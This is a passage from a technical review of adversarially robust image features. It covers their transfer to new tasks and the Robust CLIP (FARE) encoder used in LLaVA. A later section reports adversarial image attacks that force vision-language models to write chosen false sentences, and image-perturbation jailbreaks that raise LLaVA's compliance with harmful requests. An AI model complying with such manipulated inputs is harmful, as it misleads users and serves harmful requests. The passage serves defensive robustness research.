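The gains on CIFAR-10 also depend on the details of training. In 2019, Shafahi and colleagues found that frozen robust features gave lower clean accuracy than frozen clean features (88.33% versus 90.49%). Utrera and colleagues point out that the 2019 study used an ℓ∞ bound of 5/255, while they used an ℓ2 bound. The choice of bound can't be the whole reason for the different results, because Salman and colleagues report in their appendix that an ℓ∞ bound of 4/255 raised ResNet-50's frozen-feature accuracy from 78.16% to 93.35%. The clean ResNet-50s in the Shafahi and Salman studies differ by 12 points on the same task, so how each group prepared the images and trained the last layer must matter a great deal.

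### How less accurate networks can have more useful features

Utrera and colleagues suggest that robust features transfer well because they represent shapes more than textures. On Stylized ImageNet, which replaces the textures of ImageNet photographs with those of paintings, the robust network had 20.1% accuracy and the clean one 11.4%. After fine-tuning on such images, they reached 64.2% and 36.1%. The robust source network also did better on a blurred version of Caltech-101, scoring 85.3% against 80.7%.

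A preference for shape is not enough to explain why adversarially trained networks transfer better, though. Salman and colleagues also tested networks trained on Stylized ImageNet, which discourages reliance on texture without using adversarial attacks. These networks transferred worse than adversarially trained ones on every dataset tested. Utrera and colleagues found that training with random noise also improved transfer, but much less than adversarial training did. Training with a single-step attack worked almost as well as training with a 20-step attack.

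ImageNet accuracy is an imperfect guide to transfer because it measures how well features separate 1,000 particular classes, some of which differ only in fine detail. A fragile feature that helps there may be irrelevant to a new task, and irrelevant features do the most harm when there are few training images. Suppose a new task has two classes with five training images each, and a feature takes one of two values at random for each image. The feature has a 2 in 1,024 chance of separating the ten images perfectly. Among 1,000 such features, about two will do so, and a classifier cannot tell them from useful ones. With 20 images, the expected number falls to about 0.002. If adversarial training removes many such features, its advantage should be large with little data and shrink with more, as in the table. Neither study tested this explanation directly.

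Utrera and colleagues give some evidence that robust features lead to more sensible generalisation. They estimated how strongly each of 3,200 training images influenced the prediction for each CIFAR-10 test image. The most influential training image belonged to the test image's class in 78.6% of cases with the robust source network and 55.1% with the clean one. The two networks differed in accuracy by only about four or five points.

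Among networks of similar robustness, those with higher ImageNet accuracy tend to transfer better. Salman and colleagues trained six other architectures with ε = 3 and fine-tuned them on CIFAR-10. ImageNet accuracy explained 97% of the variation in the results, compared with 79% for clean versions of the same architectures. The robust network with the lowest ImageNet accuracy, 41.03%, reached 95.99% on CIFAR-10, while its clean version had 60.97% on ImageNet and reached 95.55%. They conclude that accuracy and robustness both improve transfer but that raising one usually lowers the other, which would explain why a small ε is often best.

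### Object detection and segmentation

The evidence is less favourable for tasks that require locating objects. In *Does Robustness on ImageNet Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, Yamada and Otani (2022) used four of the ResNet-50s published by Salman and colleagues, with ℓ2 bounds of 0.1, 1, 3 and 5. They fine-tuned all the weights for object detection (drawing boxes around objects) and segmentation (assigning a class to every pixel). On clean images, the networks with larger bounds did worse on both tasks.

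Salman and colleagues had reported that robust starting weights generally improved object detection. They used different detection software and emphasised the best of several bounds, so the two results do not directly contradict each other. Yamada and Otani compared robust networks only with one another, so their results show that a larger bound hurts but not that clean weights would have been better.

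They were mainly interested in ordinary image corruptions such as noise, blur and snow. They conclude that adversarial training does not help resistance to corruption carry over to new tasks, because the network with ε = 0.1 resisted corruption best on ImageNet but worst on the new tasks. But the networks with larger bounds lost a smaller share of their accuracy on corrupted images after fine-tuning. A more cautious reading is that resistance to corruption on ImageNet poorly predicts resistance on another task.

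In another of their comparisons, architecture mattered more than training on altered images. After full fine-tuning for detection and segmentation, a Swin Transformer pretrained only on ordinary ImageNet images lost less accuracy under corruption than two ResNet-50s pretrained on deliberately altered images. None of the three networks had trained on small worst-case perturbations computed for each image, so the comparison provides little evidence about robustness to attacks.

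### Replacing the image encoder in a finished system

In all these experiments, researchers trained at least a new last layer on top of the robust features. It is harder to put a robust feature extractor into a system whose other parts stay unchanged. *Robust CLIP* (Schlarmann, Singh and colleagues, 2024) did this with two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and OpenFlamingo, which answer questions about images and caption them.

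Both models get their visual information from CLIP, the system that learned to match images with captions. CLIP has an image encoder φ and a text encoder ψ, which turn an image and a text into vectors of the same length, called embeddings. To classify an image x without further training, one writes a text t_k for each class, such as "A photo of a cat", and picks the class with the highest cosine similarity:

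$$f_k(x)=\cos\big(\phi(x),\psi(t_k)\big)=\frac{\langle\phi(x),\psi(t_k)\rangle}{\lVert\phi(x)\rVert_2\,\lVert\psi(t_k)\rVert_2}$$

LLaVA and OpenFlamingo use a trained connection to link CLIP's frozen image encoder to a large language model. The encoder was not adversarially trained, so a small perturbation of the image can change the text the system generates.

An earlier method by Mao and colleagues, called TeCoA, makes the encoder robust by ordinary adversarial training on ImageNet, with the cosine similarities as logits:

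$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;-\log\frac{e^{f_{y_i}(z)}}{\sum_k e^{f_k(z)}}$$

Here z is the perturbed version of image xᵢ, and yᵢ is its label. Schlarmann and colleagues identify two problems with this objective. It involves only the texts for the 1,000 ImageNet classes, so training can distort the embedding in ways that harm other classes. It also depends only on the embedding's direction. If training doubled the length of φ(x), every cosine would stay the same, but the language model receives the vector without rescaling, so its input would be twice as large as the ones it learned from.

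### Keeping attacked embeddings close to the clean originals

Schlarmann and colleagues propose a different objective, called FARE, which uses neither labels nor texts. Let φ_Org be the original clean encoder, whose weights stay fixed. The new encoder φ starts as a copy of it, and training solves

$$\min_{\phi}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\;\max_{\|z-x_i\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\big\lVert\phi(z)-\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x_i)\big\rVert_2^2$$

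The attack searches for the perturbed image whose new embedding is furthest from the clean image's original embedding, and training then reduces that distance. Shafahi and colleagues also penalised the distance between old and new features, but they fine-tuned a robust network and compared features only on clean images. FARE takes its targets from a clean network and applies the penalty to perturbed images.

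This one distance controls both compatibility and robustness. Suppose that for some image x it is at most r, whatever the attack does. Leaving the image unchanged is also allowed, so the new embedding of the clean image is within r of the original one. For any perturbed image z, the triangle inequality then gives

$$\lVert\phi(z)-\phi(x)\rVert_2\;\le\;\lVert\phi(z)-\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\rVert_2+\lVert\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)-\phi(x)\rVert_2\;\le\;2r$$

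An attack can therefore move the new embedding by at most 2r. The components after the encoder receive a vector within r of the original encoder's embedding of the clean image.

Schlarmann and colleagues prove a related bound for classification. For any text t,

$$\big|\cos(\phi(x),\psi(t))-\cos(\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x),\psi(t))\big|\;\le\;\frac{2}{\lVert\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\rVert_2}\,\lVert\phi(x)-\phi_{\mathrm{Org}}(x)\rVert_2$$

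The proof also holds when the new encoder receives an attacked image z instead of x. For example, if the original embedding of x has length 10 and the new embedding of z is within 0.5 of it, no cosine can change by more than 0.1. A class whose cosine was more than 0.2 above every other class's must therefore still rank first.

Training ran for two epochs on ImageNet with ten PGD steps per image, which took about 0.2% of the computation used to train CLIP. Schlarmann and colleagues trained one encoder with ε = 2/255 and one with ε = 4/255, and did the same with TeCoA for comparison.

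### LLaVA with a robust encoder

They then replaced the encoder in LLaVA-1.5, leaving the language model and the connection between the two unchanged. They attacked the complete system using the gradient of the language model's output with respect to the image. The table gives results for captioning images from COCO, a set of everyday photographs, and for answering questions from VQAv2. The caption score, CIDEr, measures agreement with human-written captions and can exceed 100. The first column gives the bound used in training. All attacks in the table use ε = 4/255.

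| Encoder in LLaVA | Captions, clean | Captions, attacked | Questions, clean | Questions, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 115.5 | 3.1 | 74.5% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 98.4 | 30.3 | 66.9% | 21.8% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 109.9 | 31.0 | 71.7% | 23.0% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 88.3 | 35.3 | 63.2% | 31.7% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 102.4 | 40.9 | 68.3% | 30.5% |

With the FARE encoder trained at 4/255, LLaVA kept about 89% of its original caption score on clean images. Under attack it kept 40% of that reduced score, whereas with the original encoder it kept almost nothing. FARE scored higher than TeCoA on clean images in every comparison, but the two were closer under attack. OpenFlamingo's results were similar, though its scores were lower.

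The choice of attack mattered a lot here too. At 4/255, OpenFlamingo with the same FARE encoder had a caption score of 55.6 under an earlier attack and 21.7 under the one Schlarmann and colleagues developed. An attacker also does far better by computing gradients through the robust encoder. When Schlarmann and colleagues instead reused perturbations computed on LLaVA with the original encoder, LLaVA with the robust encoder scored 105.3, as if there had been no attack.

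The encoders gave stronger protection against attacks that try to make LLaVA write one exact sentence, such as a false health warning. Schlarmann and colleagues tried six target sentences on 25 images each, with 10,000 steps per attack. All 150 attacks succeeded against the original encoder, even at 2/255, while none succeeded against either encoder trained at 4/255. With only 500 steps, the attack at 2/255 succeeded against the original encoder in 59.3% of cases. Forcing an exact sentence is much harder than spoiling a caption, so these results don't contradict the lower caption scores.

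Schlarmann and colleagues also tested jailbreaks, which use a perturbed image to make the model comply with harmful requests. Without any perturbation, LLaVA complied with 12 of 40 requests with the original encoder and 13 with the FARE encoder. With a perturbation of size 16/255, it complied with 24 and 15, and at 64/255 with 36 and 23. They call this test preliminary because stronger jailbreak attacks may exist. A robust encoder can at best remove the effect of the perturbation, so it doesn't prevent LLaVA from complying with harmful requests that succeed without one.

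Robust encoders also made LLaVA more likely to report objects that were not in the image. Its score on a test for this error fell from 84.5 with the original encoder to 76.3 with FARE and 72.2 with TeCoA, both trained at 4/255.

### Where the match with the original encoder breaks down

Zero-shot classification, which uses only the two CLIP encoders, gives a more detailed comparison. The table shows accuracy on ImageNet and average accuracy over 13 other datasets. The attacks were AutoAttack's two PGD-based attacks, run on 1,000 images per dataset.

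| Encoder | ImageNet, clean | ImageNet, 4/255 | Other datasets, clean | Other datasets, 2/255 | Other datasets, 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original CLIP | 74.9% | 0.0% | 73.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| TeCoA, 2/255 | 80.2% | 37.3% | 60.0% | 43.6% | 27.0% |
| FARE, 2/255 | 74.2% | 16.6% | 67.0% | 43.1% | 20.5% |
| TeCoA, 4/255 | 75.2% | 44.3% | 54.2% | 42.3% | 31.9% |
| FARE, 4/255 | 70.4% | 33.3% | 61.1% | 45.9% | 32.4% |

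TeCoA was better on ImageNet, where it had trained with the labels. FARE's main advantage was in clean accuracy on the other datasets, where it kept about seven points more than TeCoA at each training bound. Its small lead under the strongest attack comes from PCAM, a two-class set of tissue images on which the FARE encoder was at chance level (50.0% on clean images and 50.2% under attack), so the lead is not real evidence of greater robustness. Without PCAM, the last column would be 31.0% for FARE and 30.9% for TeCoA. The FARE encoder trained at 2/255 was clearly less robust at 4/255 than its TeCoA counterpart.

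The 13 datasets also show the limits of matching the original embedding. On STL-10, a set of simple object photographs, FARE at 4/255 classified 96.0% of images correctly, compared with 99.3% for the original encoder. On satellite images, accuracy fell from 62.6% with the original encoder to 18.3% with FARE. Training kept the new embedding close to the original only on ImageNet photographs, which does not ensure a match on very different images. Nern and colleagues found the same limitation in frozen robust features. FARE needs no labels, so one could train it on a wider range of images, but Schlarmann and colleagues used ImageNet to keep the comparison with TeCoA fair.

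### Why the language model can stay as it was

In LLaVA, a clean language model with seven billion parameters follows the robust image encoder. The experiments on CIFAR networks showed that clean later layers can magnify what remains of a perturbation, but the split in LLaVA is in a favourable place because nearly all the image processing happens in the robust encoder. Shafahi and colleagues likewise kept robustness when they placed several clean layers after a robust network's last feature vector.

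The order of training also helps. Bakiskan and colleagues found that a robust front protected a clean back much better when they trained the front last, with the back already fixed. FARE also trains the front last, although it never uses the language model during training. It relies on the language model having already adapted to the original embedding. Because FARE keeps the original arrangement of features, it doesn't need something like a stitching layer, as a separately trained encoder with a different arrangement would.

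The argument fits zero-shot classification better than it fits LLaVA. CLIP's encoder is a vision transformer, which produces one vector per image patch and one summary vector, and Schlarmann and colleagues applied the FARE objective only to the summary. LLaVA uses vectors from the second-to-last layer, including those for the patches, so the bound r doesn't apply directly to what the language model receives. Including all the vectors in the objective took more memory and brought no improvement, so the patch vectors apparently become more stable along with the summary, though the objective doesn't guarantee this. The caption scores under attack also show that the perturbation still causes the language model to make many mistakes.

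Later methods mostly still fine-tune CLIP but change what guides the training. *Quality Text, Robust Vision* (2025) criticises how TeCoA and FARE construct their training attacks, and uses language to guide training again. *Finetune Like You Pretrain* (2026) also returns to matching images with text. These methods can make the encoder more robust, but a text-based objective does not by itself keep the embeddings compatible with an existing language model.

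The same problem would arise for a large encoder trained adversarially from the start. It might well be more robust than one fine-tuned for two epochs, but it would have no original embedding to match, so its builders would have to train a new connection to the language model. The problem is milder for FARE in newer systems that fine-tune the image encoder together with the language model. Schlarmann and colleagues suggest applying FARE after that training, with the system's own encoder as the target.
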